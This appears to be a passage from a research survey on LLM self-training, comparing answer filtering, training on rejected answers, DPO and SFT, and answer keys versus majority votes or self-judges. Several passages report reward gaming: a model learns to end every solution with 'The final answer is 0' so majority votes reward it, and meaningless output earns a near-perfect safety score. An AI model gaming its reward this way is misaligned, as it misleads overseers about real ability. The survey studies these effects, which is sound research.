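The filter clearly matters for code. Unfiltered training lowered the score on both code benchmarks, and every filtered run did better than the unfiltered one, although one still ended below the starting model. In science, five of the nine filtered runs gained less than the unfiltered run, and the results vary erratically with n and v. Each cell appears to come from a single training run, so much of that is probably noise.

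Mathematics falls in between. Much of the 8.4-point gain comes from AIME 2026, a 30-problem competition on which the strictest filter with n = 8 gained 10.0 points and the next strictest only 1.7. On the four mathematics benchmarks that Lee and Liang used to choose checkpoints, the unfiltered model gained 3.8 points on average and the strictest one 5.0. The filter accounts for about a quarter of the total gain on these four benchmarks and nearly three quarters on the set that includes AIME 2026.

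Lee and Liang also replaced the three checks with a single question about whether the solution was correct, keeping n at 8 and v at 5. The average gain in mathematics fell from 8.4 points to 4.9. They attribute the difference to the structure of the full version, but that version also uses 15 votes per solution instead of five, so its larger gain may just come from stricter filtering.

Training on every accepted solution, instead of one per question, also reduced the gain to 4.9 points, perhaps because easy problems then make up more of the data.

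Using the full filter to answer test questions, without any training, raised the 4B model's average by 7.4 points but required up to 168 model calls per question. This gain is close to a direct measurement of the generation-verification gap. The trained model gained 8.4 points, which shows that SFT produced about as much improvement as the filter could provide.

### How much a wrong answer costs

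When a model judges its own answers, an unknown share of the answers it accepts are wrong. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used outside checks to control the filter's precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct, while keeping the training method fixed.

They first asked Qwen3-14B to write complete video games for the Godot engine from one-paragraph descriptions. A game passed their strict check if it launched without errors. The lenient check only opened and closed the project, and it filtered out almost nothing, accepting 887 of the starting model's 888 attempts. They trained one model on 67 games that passed the strict check and another on 67 that passed the lenient one, adding the same 111 example games to both training sets.

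On new types of game, the starting model's projects launched 8.8% of the time. Strict filtering raised this to 13.6%, while lenient filtering left it nearly unchanged at 8.6%. Of the 67 games in the lenient set, 54 didn't launch. Two more rounds with the strict check brought the launch rate to 42.2%.

Launching is a low bar for a game, so Zhou and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on APPS programming problems, where unit tests check whether a solution works. They mixed correct and incorrect solutions in set proportions, always 1,300 in total and always to the same problems, and trained with 23 random seeds:

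| Share of correct solutions | 100% | 87.5% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in solve rate, points | 7.39 | 6.32 | 5.37 | 3.59 | 1.89 |

The gain is almost exactly proportional to the share of correct solutions. If this also holds for unfiltered samples, a model that is right 20% of the time would gain about 1.5 points from training on them and 7.4 points after perfect filtering. The filter would then account for four fifths of the gain, compared with one fifth for a model that is right 80% of the time.

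But some incorrect solutions are closer to correct than others. In a related test, training on solutions that passed at least half of the unit tests, but not all, raised the solve rate by 2.11 points. Training on solutions that were valid code but failed at least one test lowered it by 0.10 points. Strict proportionality would predict no gain in either case, so the model evidently still learns something from nearly correct programs.

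Accepting wrong solutions did more harm than rejecting correct ones. Replacing a quarter of the correct solutions with wrong ones lowered the score by 1.58 points, while discarding three quarters of the correct solutions lowered it by only 0.03, as long as enough remained to give each problem the same number of examples. A strict filter therefore does little harm when samples are plentiful, which agrees with Lee and Liang's results for n = 8 in mathematics. Extra sampling helped only with a strict filter. Going from 8 to 32 samples per problem added 1.62 points with the full unit tests, but only 0.31, indistinguishable from zero, when the filter accepted partly working code.

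This asymmetry is specific to positive-only training. Under GRPO, when the check wrongly rejects a correct answer, training makes that answer less likely rather than just leaving it out. When Zhou and colleagues had the check reject a quarter of the correct answers, 60.8% of the model's samples during training were correct, compared with 69.6% under an accurate check.

### When the model doesn't copy the answer

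Filtering matters less if training doesn't imitate the answer directly. *UniEvo-VL* (Wu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) trains an image generator, Qwen-Image-2.1, with help from a separate critic model. The critic lists the faults in a draft image and rewrites the prompt to fix them. The generator is given only the original prompt, and training moves it towards what a slowly updated copy of itself, given the rewritten prompt, would do at each step of drawing the image.

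An optional filter tests each rewritten prompt. The generator draws a new image from it, and the example counts only if the critic accepts the result. Wu and colleagues trained with and without this filter and scored the models on GenEval2, a test of how well images match detailed prompts:

| Training updates | 0 | 40 | 80 | 100 | 120 | 140 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 13.45 | 27.69 | 33.21 | 37.27 | 36.36 | 39.43 | 37.94 |
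| With the filter | 13.27 | 29.94 | 36.51 | 35.31 | 36.91 | 36.86 | 39.37 |

The unfiltered model gained 24.49 points. The filtered model gained 26.10 points from its own starting score, or 25.92 if both gains are measured from the unfiltered model's starting score. Each model was ahead at some point, and each version was run only once, so the difference could be due to chance.

Even in the unfiltered version, the critic chose which drafts needed correcting and wrote every correction, so the comparison measures only the effect of the second look. Another control removed more of the critic's contribution by having an ordinary prompt-improving tool rewrite the prompts without access to any draft, and the score still rose by 18.94 points. So better prompts account for most of the gain, and feedback on the actual image accounts for a smaller part.

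SFT on images that had passed the filter reduced the share of development-set requirements that the model's images met from 80.7% to 72.5% within 50 updates. Wu and colleagues tried only a few settings, but in their system, how training used an accepted example mattered more than whether the filter had accepted it.

*On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) reports a similar tolerance for errors in language models. Its method also gives a teacher copy of the model extra information, in this case an answer the model generated earlier, instead of having the model imitate that answer. Without filters it gained 5.2 points, and two filters that needed no answer key added another 5.0. When a program replaced three quarters of the candidate answers with wrong ones, the method stayed 3.3 points above the starting model, while ordinary SFT ended 4.4 points below it.

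### Training only on wrong answers

Training only on wrong solutions can work almost as well as training only on correct ones, which suggests that correct answers are not the whole source of the gain. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-4B write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems, which gave 22,222 correct solutions and 25,778 incorrect ones. They then trained other models on one set or the other. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the models trained on incorrect solutions achieved 94.7% of the gain of those trained on correct ones.

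The models even improved on the problems whose incorrect solutions they had been trained on. Qwen3-4B-Base solved about 13% of the training problems at first, 36.4% after training on correct solutions, and 34.6% after training on incorrect ones. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models mostly learned to reason at length, step by step, and that a solution can demonstrate this even if it contains a mistake.

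This is distillation, though, since the solutions came from another model that already had the skill. Most of the models trained on them were base models, which had a lot to gain from long reasoning of any kind. The wrong solutions also came disproportionately from harder problems, which may have partly offset their errors.

The APPS experiment is closer to a test of wrong answers in self-training. Training on the all-wrong set did not raise the solve rate, and it lowered pass@8 by 3.16 points. The model had already gone through SFT on correct solutions in the same format, so it had no new style to learn from its own faulty programs.

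### What decides how much the filter adds

A rough formula brings these results together:

$$\text{gain} \approx B + \pi C$$

Here π is the share of correct answers in the training data, C is the gain that depends on those answers being correct, and B is the gain from everything else, such as learning a format or cleaning up the token probabilities. A filter that raises the share from π₀ to π₁ adds C(π₁ − π₀), minus any loss from training on less data. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, B is nearly the whole gain. On APPS, B is close to zero, and for Lee and Liang's code model it seems to be negative.

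Starting accuracy matters because it sets π₀. In *Terminal-Universe* (2026), which trained an agent on a teacher's command-line sessions, about 72% of the easier sessions passed the check, and filtering raised the score from 56.0 to 56.4. About half of the harder sessions passed, and filtering raised the score from 53.2 to 55.4. These differences are within the margins of error, but filtering helped more where fewer sessions passed, as expected. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) also found the largest benefit on its hardest mathematics tasks, where filtering raised a multimodal model's success rate from 16% to 23%.

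On some tasks, bad examples hurt training more than the formula suggests. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) trained GLM-4.6 on 1,181 of its own attempts at long agent tasks. The model's average score was 0.421 with filtering. Without filtering it was 0.205, far below the starting model's score. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on its own revisions of earlier answers, and filtering raised pass@1 from 0.529 to 0.630. The filtered set was only about a tenth smaller than the unfiltered one, so a fairly small number of bad revisions may have caused much of the difference.

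A model can score higher by formatting its answers better, without gaining ability. Lee and Liang's smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, rose from 16.7% to 26.4% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test with four options per question. Guessing would score 25%, so the model probably learned to finish its answers properly and may have learned little science. When generating the data, Lee and Liang discarded answers with unfinished reasoning or no final answer. If they did this for the "unfiltered" runs too, those runs were filtered for format, which could explain some of their gains in mathematics and science.

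The results conflict most on code, where unfiltered training helped every model in Zhang and colleagues' experiments but hurt Lee and Liang's. The two groups used different versions of Qwen3 and sampled differently. Lee and Liang used a temperature of 0.8 and a top-p of 0.95. Compared with Zhang and colleagues' settings, these change the model's probabilities much less at forks, where several next tokens are plausible, and remove less of the tail at locks, where one token is clearly favored. Lee and Liang also trained much longer. Zhang and colleagues trained their reasoning models on about 10,000 examples, roughly one pass over the data. Lee and Liang's recipe allowed for about 256,000, counting repeats. With 9,168 code questions, that could mean going over each answer dozens of times. That much repetition could teach a model the particular mistakes in its samples, which would make a filter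 matter much more. Nobody seems to have run both sampling recipes on the same model with and without a filter, so this explanation remains a guess.

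## What training on rejected answers adds

Filtering discards the answers that fail, while training on preference pairs uses them as examples to move away from. Measuring what the failed answers add requires changing the training method while keeping the same verdicts on which answers pass.

Yuan and colleagues ran a test of this kind with their self-judge. They added 11,254 answers that had scored a perfect 5 to the human-written seed answers and applied SFT to the mixture, tuning the weight of the added data. The resulting model won 29% of comparisons with the SFT baseline and lost 30%, and no other configuration they tried helped either. DPO on only 3,964 preference pairs produced a model that won 49.2% of comparisons with the same baseline and lost 14.5%.

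The two runs used the scores somewhat differently, though. One kept only answers with a perfect 5, which partly selects for easy prompts, because almost any answer to an easy prompt can score a 5. The other compared two answers to the same prompt. Some of its advantage may therefore come from fairer comparisons rather than from the rejected answers.

### The same answer key, with and without wrong solutions

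Pang and colleagues avoided this problem by using an answer key and training several models on the same correct solutions. For GSM8K, they sampled 30 solutions to each problem from Llama 2 70B Chat and made at most ten pairs per problem, each with a correct and an incorrect solution. They did much the same for MATH and ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The table shows accuracy after one round.

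| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| SFT on the correct solutions | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO on the pairs | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| SFT on the correct solutions, then DPO | 60.3% | 83.5% | 10.5% |
| DPO plus SFT term | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |

With the SFT term in place, training on the wrong solutions added 7.9 points on GSM8K, 5.0 on ARC and 0.9 on MATH. Each pair contains two solutions, so training on pairs uses more text than SFT, but that doesn't explain the gap, because doubling the SFT data raised SFT's GSM8K score only to 66.9%.

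Plain DPO did worse than SFT on two of the three tasks, so training on wrong solutions doesn't automatically help. The size of the benefit also varies a lot by task, since SFT alone achieved 83% of the best method's gain on MATH, 55% on GSM8K and 29% on ARC.

### Why subtracting a rejected answer helps

Part of that variation follows from the earlier result that the average of ∇log p over a model's own answers is zero. Take one prompt, and let q be the share of the model's answers that pass the check. Let g₊ be the average of ∇log p over the passing answers and g₋ the average over the failing ones. Then:

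$$q\,g_+ + (1-q)\,g_- = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g_+ = -\frac{1-q}{q}\,g_-$$

On average, then, the first step of SFT on passing answers moves the model in exactly the same direction as a step away from failing ones. The difference is in strength. If 90% of the answers pass, g₊ is only a ninth as long as g₋. SFT on answers that the model was already likely to give changes little, because each answer's push mostly cancels against the others', and the small remainder is easily lost in the noise. Subtracting a failing answer gives a much stronger signal:

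$$g_+ - g_- = \frac{g_+}{1-q}$$

When 90% of answers pass, this is ten times as long as g₊. When 10% pass, it is only about 1.1 times as long, so rejected answers should add little on problems that the model usually gets wrong.

By this formula, SFT supplies a share 1 − q of the push that the pairs supply. If the starting accuracies in the table stand in for q, the predicted shares are 88% on MATH, 44% on GSM8K and 22% on ARC, against measured shares of 83%, 55% and 29%. Such a close match must be partly luck, since training goes far beyond the first step and there are only three tasks, but the measured shares do fall in the predicted order.

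### Training only against wrong answers

If correct and incorrect answers guide a model in the same direction, it should be able to improve by learning only from its mistakes. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-Math-7B in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*. The model wrote eight new solutions at a time to problems from MATH, and the researchers trained it on only the correct ones, only the incorrect ones, or both. Their training made incorrect solutions less likely, whereas Yu and colleagues used SFT to make the model imitate them.

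| Training uses | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (start) | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Incorrect solutions only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| Both (GRPO) | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, correct ones at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

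The pass@1 scores after training are close together, as the argument suggests. The clearest difference is in pass@256 on MATH, where training on correct solutions alone cost the model 5.7 points. It lost the ability to solve some problems that it used to solve occasionally. (AIME has only 30 problems, so 53.3% is two more than 46.7%.)

Raising the total probability of correct answers is the same objective as lowering the total probability of incorrect ones, because the two totals always add to 1. Zhu and colleagues present them as different objectives, but the difference in results must come from details that the averages leave out, such as the small number of samples.

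Suppose a problem has two equally good solutions, B and C, each with a probability of 20%. Eight samples might include three Bs and one C. Training on the correct answers then raises B's probability more than C's, so B is more likely to dominate the next batch, and after many batches C may be almost gone. Training only against the wrong answers shifts probability away from them, and B and C gain equally.

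When training lowers the probability of a wrong token, the freed probability goes mainly to the tokens that were already likely. In Zhu and colleagues' analysis, pushing down one token raises the score of every other token in proportion to its current probability. Suppose a wrong token has a probability of 60% and two alternatives have 30% and 10%. One fairly large training step changes these to about 50%, 38% and 11%. This works well if the model's second choice is usually right.

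Qwen3-4B can answer with or without a long stretch of reasoning first. In its non-reasoning mode, training against incorrect solutions raised its accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, almost the 94.5% it reaches in its reasoning mode. Training on correct solutions alone brought no improvement. Zhu and colleagues think that training only on correct solutions reinforced the model's current way of answering and suppressed the better one.

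### Pairs that need no judge

The difference in quality between two answers can be useful for training even if neither answer is worth imitating. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) calls this difference the delta. To test the hypothesis, the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B answer 50,000 prompts and paired each answer with one from a 3-billion-parameter model in the same family. They always used the larger model's answer as the chosen one, without comparing the two.

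| Training | Average over eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 63.9 |
| SFT on the model's own answers | 62.7 |
| DPO, own answer over the smaller model's | 64.3 |
| DPO, smaller model's answer over own | 63.2 |

The chosen answers were the model's own greedy ones, so it had nothing new to learn by imitating them. The gain of 0.4 points is small enough that the experiment needs repeating, but SFT on the same answers and DPO on the reversed pairs both lowered the score.

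The differences were larger when the answers came from older, weaker models. SFT on the better answer in each pair lowered the 8B model's average from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5.

The method also did about as well as a full-scale recipe. Tülu 3 is an open model whose developers built preference pairs with much larger models and had GPT-4o score the answers. Its SFT model averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks, and DPO on the original pairs raised that to 63.0. Starting from the same SFT model, DPO reached 63.4 when the chosen answers came from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected ones from a 1.5-billion one. The 3-billion model itself averaged only 57.5, so the trained model scored well above the model that wrote its chosen answers.

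Geng and colleagues prove a version of this for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Each model is a direction, and its accuracy depends only on its angle to the true direction. Suppose two teachers have cosines of 0.3 and 0.1 with the true direction, and the student has 0.8. Imitating either teacher would make the student less accurate. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels to the other's moves it along the difference between the teachers' directions, which has a component of 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 towards the true direction.

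The rest of the difference comes from the teachers' mistakes. In a high-dimensional space, these are usually almost at right angles to the student's own mistakes, so they do little harm at first. They build up with longer training, so the proof limits the number of steps.

A direction also has no natural stopping point. In another experiment, Geng and colleagues counted bold section headings in the answers of Llama 3.2 3B, which started at 5.9 per answer:

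| Training | Headings per answer |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers with three headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, three headings over two | 81.1 |
| DPO, three headings over three | 6.1 |
| DPO, two headings over three | 1.1 |

SFT moved the model towards using three headings. DPO trained it to favour more headings, and it eventually made nearly every word a heading. A self-judge with a slight preference for long answers could make answers keep growing in the same way, which may be part of why the answers from Yuan and colleagues' model more than doubled in length over two rounds.

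A difference in quality between the two answers in a pair doesn't always help. The Tülu model got worse when it was trained on pairs with one answer from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and the other from a 14- or 32-billion-parameter one. Both answers were much better than Tülu's own, and DPO made both less likely.

### A judge with and without pairs

Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, varied both the judge and the use of rejected answers in one experiment. Their method, Self-Improving Pretraining, trains a model to continue web documents 128 tokens at a time. They used a Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion parameters and documents that included a lot of unsafe text. A separate, larger model rewrote each original continuation to make it safer, and another chose between the rewrite and the Llama model's own attempt.

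The quality columns show how often a GPT-OSS-120B judge preferred the trained model's continuation to the starting model's.

| Training | Quality, ordinary text | Quality, unsafe text | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 50.0% | 76.9 |
| SFT on the rewrite, no judge | 52.7% | 50.6% | 86.5 |
| SFT on the judge's choice | 49.0% | 51.8% | 85.0 |
| DPO, rewrite over own attempt, no judge | 53.6% | 83.1% | 77.7 |
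| DPO, judge picks the chosen one | 60.2% | 87.2% | 81.9 |

When the preceding text was unsafe, training on the rejected continuations raised quality by more than 30 points, with or without a judge. The judge added 4 to 7 points with DPO but made no consistent difference with SFT. Similarly, in the comparison between self-rewarding and self-judged rejection sampling, the judge's scores had little effect until training used them to build preference pairs.

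On safety, however, both SFT versions scored higher than their DPO counterparts. DPO only has to widen the gap in likelihood between a rewrite and the model's own text, which doesn't guarantee that the model will write like the rewrite. Letting the judge choose among the original text and 16 attempts by the model largely solved this. With DPO, the safety score rose to 91.1 and quality on ordinary text rose to 73.6%.

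Tan and colleagues also used SFT to train the model on a single attempt of its own, without a judge or a rejected answer. The model began to produce meaningless strings of words and symbols, and this output received a nearly perfect safety score of 99.5.

### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

DPO can lower the probability of the chosen answer, as happened in Pang and colleagues' experiments. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that both the chosen and the rejected answer also become less likely on test data. Other answers then become more likely, and these aren't always good.

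In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained small models to prefer one single-word answer to another. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes".

A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose the model represents words on a scale from negative to positive, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. If "No" is the chosen answer and "Never" the rejected one, the DPO step moves the model's internal state by the chosen word minus the rejected one, which is −1 − (−2) = +1. Each word's score changes by its position times that step, so "Never" falls by 2, "No" falls by 1 and "Yes" rises by 1. The gap between "No" and "Never" has widened, as DPO requires, but the model is now more likely to answer "Yes" because the subtraction removed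 the negative meaning that "No" and "Never" share.

Whole answers behave similarly. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3 8B to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate *fell* from 74.4% to 33.4%. They measure the risk for each pair with a similarity score:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle h_c, h_r\rangle - \lVert h_c\rVert^2$$

Here h_c and h_r are the sums of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen and the rejected answer. A high score means the model represents the two answers similarly. Removing high-scoring pairs prevented the fall in refusals better than adding an SFT term did.

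In self-training, the chosen and rejected answers usually come from the same model. What they share cancels out, which makes the useful difference easier to learn. But if they share too much, the cancellation can remove what made the chosen answer good.

Pang and colleagues' SFT term guards against this. Training with the term reached 73.1% on GSM8K, while running SFT first and DPO afterwards reached only 60.3%.

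The term doesn't always help. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) reports that adding it to repeated rounds of DPO made a mathematics model worse. The paper suggests that the term further narrowed the range of the model's answers, the same side effect that Zhu and colleagues found when training on correct answers alone.

### Where positive-only training keeps up

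The case for training on rejected answers is weakest when the model keeps generating new solutions that are checked against an accurate answer key. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* compares several methods under these conditions, with four solutions per problem. RAFT trains only on correct solutions, and RAFT++ adds a correction for how much the model has changed since it wrote them. The paper's version of Reinforce rewards correct solutions with +1 and wrong ones with −1. The scores are averages over three mathematics benchmarks.

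| Method | Trains on wrong solutions | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | no | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | no | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| Repeated DPO | yes | 48.8% | – |
| Reinforce | yes | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| Reinforce, mixed prompts only | yes | 56.4% | 28.5% |
| GRPO | yes | 56.3% | 28.4% |

GRPO beat RAFT++ by only 0.2 points on the Qwen model and 0.8 on the Llama model. Training on wrong solutions did harm in some cases, as Reinforce and repeated DPO both scored below RAFT++.

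"Mixed prompts only" means dropping every prompt whose sampled solutions were all correct or all wrong. This filtering raised Reinforce by 2.5 points on the Qwen model and 4.3 on the Llama model, enough to match GRPO. Most of the benefit seems to come from dropping the all-wrong prompts, because removing those alone clearly raised the reward during training, while removing only the all-correct ones did little. On an all-wrong prompt, Reinforce makes every sampled solution less likely with no correct one to make more likely, and those updates are mostly noise.

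But this can't be the whole explanation. Another variant subtracted each prompt's average reward, which also removes the training signal from prompts whose answers are all wrong, and it didn't raise the reward.

RAFT++ also learned faster than GRPO for about the first 100 iterations. Then its solutions became less varied, its progress slowed, and GRPO overtook it. On the Llama model, loosening the limit on how much an update could raise a token's probability preserved more variety and improved RAFT++'s later results. RAFT++ can therefore get some of the benefit of training on wrong solutions without using them.

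Positive-only training did much worse when the samples were old. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on procedural counting problems, such as filtering a range of integers and summing the rest. Rejection-sampling self-training used 192 solutions per prompt, all sampled from the starting model, while GRPO sampled new solutions at each of its 300 steps. The starting model solved 67.3% of the test problems.

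| Training prompts | Rejection sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 65.9% | 74.3% |
| 100 of mixed difficulty | 69.6% | 78.8% |
| The 73 mixed ones that the model sometimes solved | 66.9% | 77.8% |

Chaudhry tried nine configurations for rejection sampling on each set of prompts and only one for GRPO, so poor tuning doesn't explain the gap. GRPO also learns nothing from prompts whose answers all get the same reward, but this doesn't explain the gap either, because restricting rejection sampling to the 73 prompts with mixed results didn't help.

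Fresh samples explain part of the gap. Three rounds of rejection sampling, with the second and third using new solutions from the latest model, closed 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap on the 73 prompts. Training on wrong answers can't be credited with all of the other 7.7 points, because GRPO also refreshed its samples far more often and gave more weight to rare successes. Hard prompts made up a third of the mixed set but supplied only 7% of the solutions that rejection sampling kept. Most of GRPO's gain on that set came from hard test problems, where it raised accuracy from 29% to 58%.

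Positive-only training can also work better for a model that is weak at the task. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) compares training on only correct answers with training on only incorrect ones in mathematics and logic. Either worked where the model was already strong, but correct answers worked better where it was weak. This fits Zhu and colleagues' analysis, because lowering the probability of a wrong answer mostly raises that of the next most likely answer, which is often also wrong when the model is weak.

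## How much depends on who does the judging

Unlike the tests of rejected answers, which varied how training used the same verdicts, a test of the judge keeps the training method fixed and changes where the verdicts come from. Wang and colleagues ran a small test of this kind when they replaced the self-judge with AutoJ, but their three judges may have been about equally accurate. It is more informative to compare an answer key with a majority vote, or a good judge with one that is close to guessing.

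### One stream of problems, two filters and a teacher

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds in several versions, all on the same stream of 256 new problems per round. Each of the three main versions kept at most one solution per problem and applied SFT to the kept solutions:

- **Majority vote.** The model writes eight solutions, and the most common final answer counts as correct.
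- **Answer key.** The model writes four solutions, and a program keeps one that matches the known answer, as in STaR.
- **Teacher.** A larger model, gpt-oss-120b, writes the solutions, and the same answer key filters them.

A fourth version used the majority vote as a reward for reinforcement learning. The test set was the 60 AIME 2025 and 2026 problems, with 128 samples per problem. The last column counts improvements among the 22 problems that the starting model almost never solved.

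| Verdict | Who wrote the solutions | Change in accuracy, points | Rarely solved problems that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, three seeds | The model | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Answer key, one seed | The model | +1.8 | 2 |
| Answer key, three seeds | The teacher | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 10, 11, 8 |
| Majority vote as a reward, one seed | The model | +1.6 | 1 |

The teacher version changes who writes the solutions as well as the filter. It uses the same answer key as the second row, so its extra 11 to 14 points come from who wrote the solutions rather than from who judged them.

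Only the first two rows compare judges under SFT, and they show no clear difference. The vote was right on 70–81% of the training problems, so between a fifth and a third of its examples ended in a wrong answer, yet the answer-key run still falls within the range of the three vote runs. The answer-key run had slightly less data, with 205 to 220 examples per round compared with about 250 for the vote runs, because a vote nearly always produces a winner, right or wrong.

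In a side experiment, the model voted on answers to the AIME problems themselves and trained on the majority answers. Those answers were right only 26–30% of the time, but accuracy still rose by 2.5 points. That gain could be noise, since accuracy varied by almost 5 points between seeds, but it is at least as large as the gain from training with the answer key.

### Problems gained and lost

An average score can hide a model learning some problems while losing others, so Xu and colleagues also tracked individual problems, though apparent changes can be misleading. Even the untrained model seemed to lose nine problems and gain six when they tested it twice on 200 MATH problems, with one greedy answer each. Most of these changes came from the server handling many requests at once, which slightly alters the output.

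For AIME, they therefore pooled 11 evaluations of the untrained model, which gave 1,408 samples per problem. They then tested whether a trained model solved each problem more often than expected from this baseline. The test found no improvements when they applied it to the untrained model.

The 22 rarely solved problems are those with at most five successes in the 1,408 samples. The teacher's larger overall gain doesn't fully explain its advantage on them. In a statistical model of the results, the teacher's effect on the odds of solving a problem was almost seven times as large for these problems as for the others. Both kinds of filtered self-training raised the odds by roughly the same factor for rare and common problems, as sharpening would. For the ten problems that the untrained model never solved, the comparison between teacher and vote is inconclusive.

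Losses were measured on 1,163 MATH problems that the model solved about half the time. A problem counted as lost if the model at first solved it at least half the time, but its solve rate later fell below 41% and did not recover.

| | Gained | Lost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 149 | 106 | 55.0% → 60.6% |
| Majority vote | 145 | 88 | 55.0% → 59.0% |
| Untrained model, typical | 10 | 8 | – |

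The model therefore got worse at some problems even with an accurate filter. In each run, more than half of these drops in solve rate were larger than any change between two tests of the untrained model.

The answer key did look better in repeat runs with other seeds. It raised accuracy by 5.6 to 6.9 points every time, while the vote changed it by +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points. The vote was right more than 90% of the time on these easier training problems, so its few errors seem unlikely to explain such a large difference. The two versions also sampled differently, and three seeds are too few for a firm conclusion.

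All of these runs were short, at about 270 steps, and used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Xu and colleagues conclude only that this amount of training didn't expand what Qwen3-8B could do, and they leave open whether longer self-training would.

### The runs that collapsed

The reinforcement-learning version made solutions that disagreed with the majority less likely instead of just leaving them out. On AIME, with all three seeds, the model began to repeat itself until it hit the length limit. This cut off 100% of its answers after one round with one seed, 95.6% after two rounds with another, and 76.4% after three rounds with the third. The three runs used the same problems in the same order, and their first-round votes were almost equally accurate, at 77.0–77.9%.

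The vote was not a reliable warning sign. With one seed, its accuracy rose from 77.9% to 85.1% between the first and second rounds, while the share of test answers cut off rose from 47% to 96%. A developer without an answer key would have seen the model's answers agree with each other more and more.

It is unclear whether the vote caused the collapse, because Xu and colleagues had no matching run with an answer key and didn't try other learning rates. On the easier problems, with a shorter length limit, the same method raised accuracy from 53.0% to 58.3%.

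### A vote can match an answer key

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the missing comparison on other models in *SeRL*. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with reinforcement learning on the MATH training problems, once with the answer key as the reward and once with a majority vote over 16 answers. They also tried SFT. The table shows average scores over five mathematics benchmarks; the starting model averaged 47.3.

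| Source of the verdict | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 45.3 | 54.6 |
| Answer key | 46.6 | 53.8 |

Changing the judge moved the average by about a point in either column, while changing the training method moved it by 7 to 9 points. As in *Phantom Gains*, a stronger model's solutions worked better than the model's own, with SFT reaching 52.4. Most of the gain from reinforcement learning came from one benchmark, a set of problems about tables, where the score rose from 46.4 to about 70. That jump may partly reflect learning how to read or present the answers. With Qwen2.5-7B, the vote again did as well as the key, but neither raised the average by more than a point.

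The vote also agreed with the answer key much better than a written self-judgment did. Fang and colleagues measured agreement on MATH-500 by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical rewards and around 0 for unrelated ones:

| Reward for Llama 3.2 3B | Similarity to the answer key |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.75 |
| Entropy-based reward, which groups answers by meaning | 0.65 |
| The model's own score out of 5 | 0.17 |
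| Reward model trained on AI feedback | 0.01 |

If the rewards were coded as +1 and −1, the error figures given alongside imply that about 85% of the vote's verdicts were right.

The weak self-judge did serious damage when it supplied preference pairs. Fang and colleagues compared self-rewarding with Pang and colleagues' method, which builds its pairs from an answer key:

| Average over five benchmarks | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
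|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, self-judge | 47.3 | 43.4 | 36.3 | 32.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, answer key | 47.3 | 47.8 | 47.7 | 45.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, self-judge | 69.3 | 70.2 | 70.3 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, answer key | 69.3 | 67.2 | 68.0 | 67.0 |

By the third round, Llama scored 13.5 points higher when an answer key judged its responses than when it judged them itself. For Qwen, whose written scores agreed better with the key, self-judging did slightly better. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the answer-key method adds an SFT term and used the MATH problems, while the self-rewarding model wrote its own problems. Still, it shows that a bad enough judge can make a large difference.

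Voting can also reward wrong answers if they agree. When Fang and colleagues trained the model on very hard problems it had written, it learned to end every solution with "The final answer is 0", even after correct reasoning. All 16 answers then agreed, so all earned the reward, and accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 11.6%. Training only on problems where the most common answer got between 20% and 80% of the votes prevented this.

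### Reading the verdict from the model's probabilities

Counting final answers doesn't work on open-ended prompts, but a model trained with DPO also implicitly favors the answer whose probability rose more during training. Zhou and colleagues found this preference more useful than a score the model writes out, for one weak model. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) based their method in *Spread Preference Annotation* on it.

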